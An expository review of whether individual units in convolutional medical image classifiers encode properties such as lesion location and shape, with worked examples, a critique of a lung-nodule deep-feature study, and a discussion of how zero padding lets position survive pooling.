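# Whether neurons in medical image classifiers specialise for properties such as location and shape

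## What it means for a neuron to specialise

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that classifies images by passing them through layers of small filters, whose values it learns from examples. CNNs came to dominate computer vision after the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and medical researchers soon adopted them. In *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) cite work on diabetic eye disease, skin lesions and the spread of cancer to lymph nodes as early signs of the method's potential.

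Training gradually adjusts the filters until the network's outputs match the diagnoses attached to a set of example images, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each filter responds to. Some have reported that individual parts of a trained network, which they call neurons by loose analogy with the brain, each respond to one property of a lesion, such as its location or outline. If that were right, a doctor could check whether a diagnosis rested on the outline of a lung nodule or on something irrelevant in the corner of the scan. But "this neuron detects shape" can mean several things, some of which are much easier to show than others.

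### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale scan enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness. The first layer slides a kernel, a small grid of weights, usually 3 × 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the products. These sums, arranged by position, form a feature map. For example, a kernel with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values along vertical edges that are brighter on the left, and values near zero over areas of uniform brightness. Most networks then replace every negative value with zero.

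Each layer applies many kernels to produce many feature maps. The next layer's kernels each run over all of these maps, so later layers can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. One kernel together with its map is a channel. A "unit" here means one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of the fully connected layers described below, and its activation is the map or single number it outputs for a given image. Calling a channel a "neuron" can mislead, because a channel applies the same kernel at every position and so is more like a sheet of identical cells than a single cell.

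A kernel centred on one of the outermost pixels extends past the edge of the image, so most networks use zero padding, which surrounds the image and each later map with a border of zeros. Padding also keeps the maps from shrinking at every layer. Networks can use pooling to shrink the maps. Max pooling, the most common kind, divides a map into small blocks, often 2 × 2, and keeps only the largest value in each, so small shifts of the lesion affect the output less.

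The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect one value in its map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Here k is the width of each layer's kernel or pooling block, and s is its stride, the number of pixels it moves at each step. A 3 × 3 convolution, a 2 × 2 pooling layer with stride 2 and another 3 × 3 convolution give a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels. The receptive field in the final maps is 212 pixels for VGG-16, a widely used older design, and 483 for ResNet-50, while a standard input image is 224 pixels wide. A late unit's output can therefore depend on the lesion, the organ around it and the edge of the image, though pixels near the centre of the receptive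 field affect it more than those near the boundary.

What remains is to turn the last stack of maps into a diagnosis. Older designs feed every value of every map into fully connected layers, in which each input has its own weight. Many newer ones use global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean. If F₁ is the mean of the first unit's map, F₂ that of the second and so on, then the score for a class such as "malignant" is

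S = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

with a separate set of weights w for each class. A last function converts the scores into probabilities. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write F as a sum over positions instead of a mean, which changes the score only by a constant factor.

The averaging step discards where a unit responded and over how large an area. For a 224-pixel image, each of ResNet-50's final maps has 7 × 7 values, 49 in total. The mean is 0.2 for a map with 9.8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, for a map with 9.8 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, and for a map with 0.2 everywhere. All three maps therefore give the same class score.

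Researchers usually grade the resulting classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased images that the classifier correctly flags against the share of healthy ones that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging an image is lowered. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three malignant nodules score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The malignant nodule scores higher in five of the six malignant-benign pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can also measure how well a single unit detects a property such as a spiky outline, using the unit's activation as the score.

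### Four meanings of "this neuron detects shape"

Saying that a unit in a lung-nodule classifier detects spiculation, the spiky outline that radiologists treat as a warning of cancer, can mean four different things. The weakest claim is correlation, which means that the unit's activation tends to be higher for spiculated nodules than for others. Exclusivity means that the unit also responds to nothing else. Use means that the classifier's output depends on the unit's response to spiculation. Clinical meaning means that a doctor would accept the property as a reason for the diagnosis.

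A small invented example shows how far correlation can be from exclusivity.

| Nodule | Outline | Diameter | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | spiculated | 24 mm | 9.0 |
| B | spiculated | 21 mm | 8.5 |
| C | spiculated | 20 mm | 6.5 |
| D | spiculated | 7 mm | 1.0 |
| E | smooth | 22 mm | 8.0 |
| F | smooth | 9 mm | 1.5 |
| G | smooth | 8 mm | 1.2 |
| H | smooth | 6 mm | 0.3 |

The unit's mean activation is 6.25 for the spiculated nodules and 2.75 for the smooth ones, and its AUC for spiculation is 0.75, so its activation does correlate with spiculation. But the mean is 8.0 for large nodules and 1.0 for small ones, whatever their outline. The unit responds to size, and it looks like a spiculation detector only because most of the spiculated nodules in this collection are large. Nodules D and E show this most clearly. Without them, every spiculated nodule would have been large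 and every smooth one small, and the unit's AUC would have been 1 for both spiculation and large size. The only remaining sign that the unit responds to size would have been that its activation rises with diameter among nodules of the same outline.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed 721,536 correctly classified photographs to AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 result, and recorded how its inner units responded. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. By a common standard, which requires three quarters of the top images to show the same thing, that unit is a butterfly detector. Yet those 59 images were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and 72 other monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold catches more monarchs but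 also includes many other images. At the threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against wrongly included images, Gale and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs.

Other images outnumber monarchs among those that strongly activate the unit in large part because monarchs made up fewer than two in every thousand photographs. At its best threshold, the unit's hit rate exceeded its rate of false responses to other images by 0.82, and an AUC is always at least as large as that difference. So a unit can have an AUC above 0.8 for a property even when nearly all the images that strongly activate it lack that property. The same can happen with medical images, where the finding of interest is often rare too. Gale and colleagues concluded that the monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. *Evaluating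 Neuron Explanations* (2025), which presents a framework for testing the labels that researchers give to units, also describes looking only at the images that activate a unit most as unreliable.

Nobody can prove that a unit responds exclusively to one property, because that would require testing it against every other property. In practice, exclusivity means that someone has ruled out the likely alternatives. For a unit that responds to a lesion's outline, these would include size, brightness, texture and location. Some units fail even a lenient version of this test because they respond to several unrelated things, and these are usually called "polysemantic".

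Whether a network uses a unit is a separate question from what the unit responds to. The standard test is ablation, in which the researcher switches a unit off and measures how the output changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, did this to an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They found that whether a unit matters depends on which output one measures. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms.

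Other experiments also show that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds to one class more than to the rest. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%, so a network can classify well with hardly any selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing such units does more damage early in training than later, so their importance may depend on the stage of training. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing. They concluded that a unit's activation, its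 selectivity and the effect of removing it are each insufficient on their own to establish its importance. All these experiments concern selectivity for whole classes, such as "trouser" or "bedroom". Selectivity for a property such as roundness, which several classes may share, could behave differently.

Ablation is also limited because it shows that the output depends on a unit, but not which of the unit's responses matter. If the unit in the table had a large weight for "malignant", removing it would badly hurt the classifier's performance because the classifier would lose the unit's response to size.

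Of the claims made about a unit, clinical meaning is the least like a measurement. The property must correspond to something in medical practice and bear on the disease in question. Size meets both conditions for a lung nodule, so the unit in the table might satisfy a doctor if it were correctly labelled as responding to size. A unit that responds to the lettering a particular scanner prints on its images could satisfy exclusivity and use but still give no valid reason for a diagnosis. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 brain-imaging studies, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) count catching a model that is right for the wrong reason among the main purposes of looking inside it. They also note that a ground truth for explanations is typically unavailable.

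A neuron fully specialises for a property, such as location or shape, if it responds only to that property and the classifier uses its response to make predictions. A stricter standard would also require the property to be clinically meaningful. A correlation between the neuron's activation and the property is, by itself, only a reason to investigate further.

### Why location and shape are a hard pair

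Size and outline are fairly easy to separate, because small spiculated nodules and large smooth ones both exist. Location and shape are harder to separate, partly because of how convolution works and partly because of how disease behaves.

A network that uses global average pooling could well contain units for shape, and it can also contain units whose pooled output reflects location in the image. Convolution treats all places alike, so if a lesion moves ten pixels to the right, its trace on the first feature map does too. Pooling would then discard the trace's position, but zero padding lets information about position through. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed that a single convolutional layer with zero padding, followed by global pooling, could distinguish perfectly between a patch at the top left and one at the bottom right. Older designs can encode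 location even more easily because their fully connected layers have separate weights for each position.

A heat map can show where in an image a classifier's score came from without showing that the classifier uses location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues make such a map by multiplying each unit's feature map by its weight for a class and adding up the results. The map will often highlight the lesion, but the score could be exactly the same if the lesion lay elsewhere.

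Location in the body differs from location in the image, and a network can detect it without relying on padding. A nodule beside the chest wall has ribs next to it, and a unit with a wide receptive field can respond to those ribs. Its activation will then correlate with location in the body, even though the unit is responding to local anatomy. In ordinary photographs, position in the image is only loosely informative (Kayhan and van Gemert note that sofas tend to be low in the frame and sky high). Medical scans follow fixed protocols, with the patient in much the same pose each time, so location in the image usually corresponds to location in the body.

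Shape can also be confused with texture. Spiculation, for example, consists of fine lines running out from a nodule, so a unit that responds to fine lines anywhere would look like a shape unit when it actually responds to texture. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) studies whole networks that trace blood vessels, and notes that the shape and texture of vessels both carry diagnostic information.

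Location and shape can also be correlated across patients because both vary with the type of disease, as they do in three common kinds of brain tumour. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, on the midline. Meningiomas grow from the membranes that cover the brain and usually have a smooth, rounded edge, whereas gliomas grow within the brain tissue and often have a ragged one. A unit that responds to either ragged edges or deep tumours will therefore correlate with both, as will a unit near the output that tracks only the diagnosis "glioma". The cases that could separate these explanations, such as a ragged tumour where smooth ones normally grow, correspond to nodules D and E in the table, and a hospital's archive may hold very few of them. Collecting more scans from the same kinds of patient would make the measured correlations more precise but wouldn't help identify which property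 a unit responds to.

What evidence would confirm that the units researchers label "location" or "shape" in a medical classifier encode a feature a clinician would recognise, and that the classifier uses that feature?

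## Lung nodules: matching single neurons to radiologists' descriptions

Radiologists use a fairly fixed vocabulary for a lung nodule's diameter, its outline, how solid it looks and which lobe it lies in. One way to name a unit is to look for the description that its activation follows most closely. A research group based mainly in Tampa, Florida, tried this. *Representation of Deep Features using Radiologist defined Semantic Features* (Paul, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reported that one or more "deep features", the numbers a network computes just before its final classification, could stand in for some of a radiologist's descriptions. A fuller account, *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features* (Paul, Schabath and colleagues, 2019), reported explanations for 26 deep features of one network and 12 of another.

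### Correlate, then replace

The scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study. Participants in its CT arm had a baseline scan and two yearly follow-ups. Paul and colleagues used the baseline scans of 185 people with lung nodules. In 58 of them, the nodule had become cancerous by the second follow-up, and the other 127 served as controls. One radiologist with seven years' experience scored 20 descriptors for each case, and software added 23 measurements, such as volume and roundness.

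Two networks supplied the deep features. Vgg-S was trained only to classify photographs, not scans. Its last hidden layer has 4,096 units, of which 3,844 were usable because they gave a nonzero output for at least one nodule. The team trained the other, much smaller network on nodules from a separate group of patients in the same trial. It produced 1,024 numbers before its final layer, 560 of them usable. The layer sizes that Paul and colleagues list imply that these numbers come from 64 channels, each with a 4 × 4 map. Strictly, then, the numbers aren't separate units, since a single channel can supply up to 16 "features", one for each position on its map.

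The test used a third classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 200). Paul and colleagues searched for the set of descriptors from which the forest best predicted cancer. They scored each set by ten-fold cross-validation, training the forest on nine tenths of the cases and testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until it had predicted every case once. With the best set, which had 13 descriptors, the forest classified 155 of 185 cases correctly (83.78%), compared with 127 for calling every nodule benign.

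They then calculated the Pearson correlation between one of the 13 descriptors, such as spiculation, and every usable deep feature across the patients. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. They replaced the spiculation scores in the forest's data with the best-correlated feature and measured the accuracy again. If accuracy returned to 83.78%, they stopped and counted that feature as explained by spiculation. If it didn't, they added the next best feature, continuing up to a total of five. They did the same with the software measurements, for which the best set had nine members and gave 156 correct classifications.

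Twelve of the 22 descriptors and measurements passed with at least one network. The table shows how many fewer cases the forest classified correctly when Paul and colleagues deleted each one without replacing it, and the strongest correlation they listed, ignoring sign. A dash means no replacement from that network reached the target.

| Descriptor or measurement | Correct cases lost by deleting it | Best correlation, photograph network | Best correlation, nodule network |
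|---|---|---|---|
| Long-axis diameter | 2 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Lobulation | 2 | 0.57 | – |
| Concavity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Spiculation | 1 | 0.41 | – |
| Texture (solid or not) | 2 | 0.31 | – |
| Cavitation (air inside the nodule) | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Vascular convergence | 1 | 0.71 | – |
| Peripheral fibrosis | 2 | 0.21 | – |
| Nodules in primary lobe | 4 | – | 0.19 |
| Circularity (software) | 4 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
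| Roundness (software) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| L5W5L5 texture (software) | 3 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that deep features could replace descriptors of size, shape and texture, whereas descriptors of location were difficult to replace. (Their totals of 26 and 12 seem to be off by one each, since the features they list by number come to 25 and 11 different ones.)

### What the crop left out

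The finding about location can be explained by how the images were prepared. Paul and colleagues took the CT slice in which the nodule was largest and kept only a box around the nodule. For Vgg-S, they then stretched the box to 224 × 224 pixels. A nodule at the top of the right lung and one at the bottom of the left lung could therefore give the same picture. Paul and colleagues note that cropping removed information about attachment to the chest lining and distance from the edge of the lung. They also flipped and rotated the images when training their own network, which tends to make a network ignore orientation. Because neither network received the nodule's location, the experiment can't show whether networks tend to encode it.

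The radiologist's scores recorded the lobe as a number, which made a match even harder to find. The right upper lobe was 1, the right middle 2, the right lower 3, the left upper 4 and the left lower 5. A correlation treats these codes as amounts, as if the left lower lobe had five times as much of something as the right upper. Suppose a collection has equally many nodules in each lobe, and one unit outputs 1 for every nodule in an upper lobe and 0 for all the others. This unit detects upper-lobe nodules perfectly, yet its correlation with the lobe code is only −0.29. A perfect detector of right-lower-lobe nodules would have a correlation of zero, because that lobe's code, 3, is the average of the five. Whether a nodule is in an upper or lower lobe also matters to doctors. *Comparison of Lung-RADS Version 2022 and British Thoracic Society Guidelines*, which covers rules for managing nodules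 found in screening, lists an upper-lobe location among the features independently associated with cancer, along with larger size and a spiculated margin.

The contrast between location and everything else is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Ten of the 22 descriptors and measurements failed with both main networks. Three of them describe location: the lobe, attachment to the chest lining, and the share of the nodule's border that touches it. The other seven are a texture measure, asymmetry, average brightness, how sharp the border looks, attachment to a blood vessel, and two measures of size (volume and short-axis diameter). It's hard to see why a network would encode a nodule's long axis but not its short one. Paul and colleagues don't report how close the failed replacements came, and the target was so exact that a single case would have been enough to miss it.

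The one location descriptor that passed, "nodules in primary lobe", is also odd, because it records whether the same lobe contains other suspicious nodules, and those lie outside the crop. The features that replaced it must have carried either some other information that helped the forest or very little information. Something similar may be true of vascular convergence, which describes blood vessels running towards the nodule from the surrounding lung. Its correlation of 0.71 is the highest of any radiologist's descriptor, although the crop can have held only the ends of those vessels. The ends may have been enough for the unit to detect convergence, or the unit may respond to something inside the nodule that tends to accompany converging vessels.

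A Vgg-S unit has a correlation of 0.43 with diameter, even though stretching every box to the same width should have removed absolute size as well. Blur is a likely reason. The example scan in the paper has pixels about 0.74 mm wide, so a 6 mm nodule is about 8 pixels across and a 20 mm nodule about 27. Stretching them to 224 pixels magnifies the small nodule 28 times and the large one only 8 times, so the small one comes out much smoother. A unit that responds to fine detail would then correlate with diameter without measuring size. If the boxes weren't square, stretching them also changed the nodules' proportions, which could help explain why roundness and circularity matched so poorly.

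Other studies crop differently, which changes the information available to their networks. *AutoRad-Lung* (2025) uses a square twice as wide as the nodule and resizes it, which keeps some of the surroundings but again removes absolute size. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) cuts a cube 64 mm wide around every nodule and never rescales it to the nodule, so a large nodule fills more of the cube than a small one. Wider crops also include anatomy that can indicate location in the body. *M3Net* (2026) compares several crop sizes and attributes the good results of medium and wide crops to vessels, the chest lining and the layout of the surrounding lung. In that comparison, ResNet-18, a standard network, reached its best accuracy (82.96%) with the widest crop. A unit for location in the body might form in such a network,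 but it could not form in Vgg-S, which received only the tight box.

### Equal accuracy is an easy target

When a descriptor was deleted, the forest classified between one and four fewer cases correctly. For spiculation the drop was one, so a unit "explained" by spiculation had to restore only one correct classification among 185 patients. Even that small drop may be partly an artefact. Paul and colleagues chose the 13 descriptors because that set scored highest on these same patients, so removing almost any of them would lower the score slightly. Each tree in a random forest also learns from a random draw of the cases, so a second run on identical data can change the count.

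Each descriptor had up to five attempts with each network, and the procedure stopped at the first success. The natural control would replace spiculation with randomly chosen units, or with random numbers, and count how often the accuracy returns to 83.78%. Paul and colleagues report no such control, so it's unclear whether the test can distinguish a unit that responds to spiculation from one that responds to nothing relevant.

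Two forests that each classify 155 of 185 cases correctly could also be wrong about entirely different patients. Removing the spiculation scores might hurt the forest on small ragged nodules, and adding a unit might restore its accuracy by helping on large smooth ones. Comparing the two forests' predictions patient by patient would have shown whether this happened.

The team also trained their small network on all 237 patients in the group from which the 185 came, then ran the replacement test on the 185. Several more descriptors passed, including lobulation, spiculation and border definition. But the network's training data included the diagnoses of the same patients used to test the forest. A feature that merely reflected memorised diagnoses would do well in place of any descriptor, so these extra matches are the least convincing in the paper.

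The replacement test measures the accuracy of a forest working mostly from a radiologist's scores, so it doesn't show whether a network uses a unit for its own diagnosis. Testing that by ablation would mean switching the unit off and checking whether the diagnosis changed. Paul and colleagues didn't do this, and they couldn't have done it with Vgg-S, which classifies photographs and makes no diagnosis. A Vgg-S unit that correlates with lobulation must be responding to a pattern that it learned from photographs and that also occurs in scans. That would make it a useful measurement for a separate classifier, but it would hardly be specialised for lung nodules.

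Several features could replace more than one descriptor. This is sometimes harmless: the four Vgg-S units that replaced lobulation were also among the five that replaced concavity, and both words describe an uneven outline. The overlap is more of a problem for unit 3353, which helped to replace both diameter and cavitation. The correlations count against the explanation that it responds only to size and that large nodules in this collection have cavities more often. If that were so, the unit's correlation with cavitation (0.39) would equal its correlation with diameter (0.43) multiplied by the correlation between diameter and cavitation. That last correlation is unreported, but it would have to be about 0.9, which is implausibly high for a length and a yes-or-no score. The reverse explanation, that the unit follows diameter only through cavitation, would need a correlation above 1, which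 is impossible. Assuming roughly linear relations, unit 3353 therefore either responds to a third property that accompanies both, such as the amount of fine detail in the stretched image, or is polysemantic, so neither "diameter" nor "cavitation" is the right name for it.

### How strong a match chance can produce

Paul and colleagues searched thousands of features for the best match to each descriptor, and a large enough search will find a good match even among features unrelated to it. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the distribution of the squared correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities in a sample of size n. The average of this distribution is 1/(n − 1), so with 185 patients a typical chance correlation is about 1/√184, or 0.07.

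The largest of many chance correlations is far bigger. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive its distribution. When the p variables in a search are independent of one another and of the quantity they are supposed to match, and R is the largest correlation among them, then for large samples

n × R² behaves like the largest of p squared draws from a standard normal distribution.

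The largest of 560 draws is typically about 3.23 in absolute value, which gives R = 3.23/√185 = 0.24. For 3,844 draws it is about 3.75, which gives R = 0.28. Even if no real relation existed, one search in twenty would produce a correlation above 0.29 among 560 features, or above 0.32 among 3,844.

The two networks differ greatly by this measure. In the photograph network, seven of the eleven best matches are above 0.32. Chance can't plausibly account for the matches of 0.57 with lobulation or 0.71 with vascular convergence. The highest match, 0.77, is with L5W5L5, a texture measurement made by running small fixed kernels over the scan, so a convolutional network may well compute something close to it. The matches for texture, roundness, circularity and fibrosis are no stronger than a search through unrelated units could produce. In the nodule network, only the match for diameter, at 0.31,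 passes the stricter threshold of 0.29. The match for cavitation, at 0.27, is about what a slightly lucky search would find.

Four of the seven best matches in the nodule network are below 0.20, which is weaker than the best match expected from 560 unrelated features. This is probably because the 560 features overlap heavily, as up to 16 of them come from the same channel. The search therefore tested far fewer than 560 independent features. The best match for circularity, 0.14, is what about a dozen unrelated features would give. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, strong correlation among half of 1,000 variables changed the distribution only modestly, but features in a network may overlap more than that. The true threshold for this network is therefore probably below 0.24, though it's hard to say by how much.

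A shuffling test would show whether the largest correlation could have arisen by chance, without assuming independence. It would randomly reassign the radiologist's scores among patients, leave the activations unchanged, record the largest correlation, and repeat this a thousand times. It would also account for units that are active for very few nodules, whose whole correlation can come from one unusual patient. Two of the Vgg-S units listed for circularity have the same correlation to four decimal places, −0.2069, which would happen if both were active for the same single nodule and zero for the other 184.

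Paul and colleagues recognised that some matches could arise by chance and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong if no relation exists.) But in their example, cavitation and unit 3353, the p-value only doubles, from 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.7 × 10⁻⁸, although the search covered 3,844 units. Multiplying by 3,844 gives 0.0002, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The same correction for the nodule network's best cavitation match gives about 0.09, which is above it. Paul and colleagues kept matches that failed their own correction, arguing that weak correlations taken together can still offer some insight. They required only that the correlation not be zero, which is true of almost any two columns of real data.

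The scores are also uncertain because they came from one radiologist. In *Qualitative (and Quantitative) Values of the Lung-RADS and Computed Tomography*, two readers scored similar signs, and their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for spicules, 0.88 for lobulation and only 0.66 for cavities. Scoring errors would usually make a real match look weaker, so some of the low correlations may understate what the units encode. Paul and colleagues also point out that their radiologist judged several slices of each scan, while the networks received one. More recent work tends to be more careful about labels. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, for example, nine radiologists scored eight descriptors.

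### Newer studies of the same descriptors

Naming a single feature after its best match has continued outside lung imaging. *Radiomics-Guided Deep Learning Networks Classify Differential Diagnosis of Parkinsonism* correlates the inner features of a network for brain scans with software measurements of particular brain regions. Feature 13280 correlated most strongly (0.607) with a texture measurement in one small region. It also correlated significantly with 96 other measurements, so any single name for it is rather arbitrary.

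Some recent lung studies use the descriptors in training instead of searching for them afterwards. In *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, Aberle, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used 1,261 nodules from the same screening trial, for which thoracic radiologists had scored 19 descriptors. They used these descriptors to train a model that links images to text. The model predicted a nodule's margin and consistency with an AUC of 0.81 each, and its attachment to the chest lining with an AUC of 0.84. So a network can learn at least one kind of location in the body, and attachment to the chest lining is one of the measurements that no feature could replace in 2019. However, these figures measure the whole model, so they don't show whether any single unit carries the information.

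Narayanan tested whether learning the descriptors helps with diagnosis by training one network to predict only cancer risk and another to predict spiculation and lobulation as well. The AUC for cancer risk was 0.552 for the first and 0.558 for the second. Both networks were barely better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether learning the descriptors would help a more accurate classifier.

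Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026) provide a better check on the 2019 matches in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*. They took two large networks already trained on CT scans, left them unchanged and fitted weighted sums of their features to radiologists' scores for 2,610 nodules. The better network, FMCIB, has 4,096 features, as many as the layer of Vgg-S that Paul and colleagues used. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the prediction accounts for, reached 0.98 on the nodules used for fitting. On nodules held back, it was 0.24 for how conspicuous the nodule was, 0.17 for spiculation, 0.15 for lobulation and close to zero for sphericity.

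An R² of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39. A fitted combination of all 4,096 features of a network built for nodules therefore predicted lobulation in new nodules less well than a single unit of a photograph network appeared to in 2019, with a correlation of 0.57. The two studies used different patients and readers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Paul and colleagues chose their units and measured the correlations on the same 185 patients, and the drop from 0.98 to 0.24 or less shows how misleading that can be. Testing the chosen units on new patients would have been fairer.

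Tushar and colleagues also predicted cancer from the eight estimated descriptors together with the nodule's size. The AUC was 0.86 on patients from the screening trial and at best 0.73 at another hospital, the same as with size alone. If predictions in the 2019 data depended as much on size, removing the forest's spiculation scores, or replacing them with almost anything else, could leave the number of patients it classified correctly nearly unchanged.

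## Finding the channels that carry position and shape

Paul and colleagues searched for units that matched a radiologist's existing descriptions, and they cropped their images so tightly that the networks had no location to encode. Another approach is to change one property of an image and record which units respond differently. Two 2021 studies by overlapping teams did this with ordinary photographs, one for an object's position in the frame and one for its outline. Both looked for groups of units instead of labelling units one at a time.

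### How position survives pooling

Zero padding marks the edge of an image because a kernel there multiplies some of its weights by the added zeros. Suppose every pixel has the value 1 and every weight in a 3 × 3 kernel is 1. The kernel outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. A kernel with weights of 1 in its left column and 0 elsewhere outputs 0 along the left edge and 2 or 3 everywhere else, so its map marks only that edge. Later layers spread these marks inwards. A kernel that receives both the mark and a signal from an object can then respond only when the object is near that edge.

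On an all-black image, the added zeros match the pixels around them. But most kernels add a constant, called a bias, to each sum, so the values in the next map can differ from the zeros added around it. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024), which studies networks that predict how objects move, supports this account. When the input images were constant and the kernels had biases, only zero padding gave good predictions. When the images were all black and the kernels had no biases, zero padding failed too.

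After global average pooling, a network can encode position only through which channels are active. Suppose one channel responds to objects near the left edge and another to objects near the right. An object on the left might give pooled values of 0.8 and 0.1, and the same object on the right might give 0.1 and 0.8. Anyone who knows which channel produced each value can tell which side the object is on, but shuffling the values destroys that information.

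Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and training a ResNet-18 to predict which cell it was in. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and the mean of each channel's map was that cell's score. They also trained a version that shuffled the pooled values before a final layer of weights, and trained both designs to classify the photograph into one of ten classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with zero padding.

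| Grid | Cell, normal order | Cell, shuffled | Class, normal order | Class, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

The perfect scores extend Kayhan and van Gemert's result from two positions to as many as 49. Padding with mirrored or repeated edge pixels also gave 100%, so zeros aren't the only cue. One likely reason is that every map ends at its border, which cuts off part of the response to a nearby object. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) describes another possible route, through layers that rescale activations using their mean and spread, calculated over all positions, so that an activation in one place affects the activations everywhere else.

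Islam and colleagues also concluded that position depends on the order of the channels while the class of an object largely doesn't. The table supports this less well. After random shuffling, the final layer can use little more than the total of the pooled values, so the network has to learn a different total for each answer. That is easier with 10 answers than with 49, and the class test had 10 answers on every grid. On the 3 × 3 grid, where the two tests have nearly the same number of answers, the shuffled accuracies are also close (78.8% for 9 cells and 73.6% for 10 classes). The networks also trained for 100 passes through the data on the class test and only 20 on the cell test. An ordinary classifier has a separate weight for every channel and never trains with shuffling, so its class scores do depend on channel order.

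Networks can also encode position without being trained to. Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained to classify ordinary photographs, then trained only a weighted sum of its pooled channels to predict the cell. They report that this recovered the location, but again only when the channels were kept in order.

However, a classifier doesn't have to use this information. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small network trained to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of a 16 × 16 image. The network lost no accuracy when the shapes were moved to the corners. It used global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each map, and had to separate only two simple shapes.

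Larger classifiers do seem to depend somewhat on position. On CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, random shifts of up to 8 pixels left a ResNet-18's answer unchanged only 70.1% of the time. When Islam and colleagues added a training penalty on the difference between the pooled values for two crops of the same photograph, this consistency rose to 85.6%, while accuracy stayed at 72.6%. On full-size photographs, the penalty raised consistency only from 89.5% to 90.2%. Some of the original inconsistency on CIFAR-100 may have come from shifts pushing content out of the frame, since 8 pixels is a quarter of the image's width.

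### Ranking channels by flipping the image

To find the channels responsible, Islam and colleagues gave a network each photograph together with its left-right mirror image. If F is the mean of a channel's map, then

flip score = average over photographs of |F(photograph) − F(mirror image)|

They took a high score as a sign that the channel encodes position, because mirroring moves objects without changing what they are.

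But mirroring also reverses every object, and that alone can produce a high score. For example, suppose a unit subtracts each pixel in a row from its right-hand neighbour and replaces negative results with zero. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, it outputs 0, 1, 0, with a mean of 1/3. Moving the edge to give 0, 1, 1, 1 leaves the mean at 1/3, so the pooled output doesn't show where the edge is. The mirror image, 1, 1, 0, 0, gives a mean of 0. The unit therefore has a flip score of 1/3 because it responds only to edges that are dark on the left.

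Islam and colleagues recognised that kernels can be lopsided and repeated the ranking with mirrored kernels. In one version, they passed each photograph and its mirror image through a network whose kernels they had flipped. In another, they passed the unflipped photograph through both the original network and the flipped one. Neither version solves the problem, because mirroring every kernel gives the same maps as mirroring the photograph, only reversed, and reversing a map doesn't change its average. Apart from small effects of stride, all these rankings measure the same differences, so similar results were to be expected. Shifting the photograph instead of mirroring it would have separated position from orientation.

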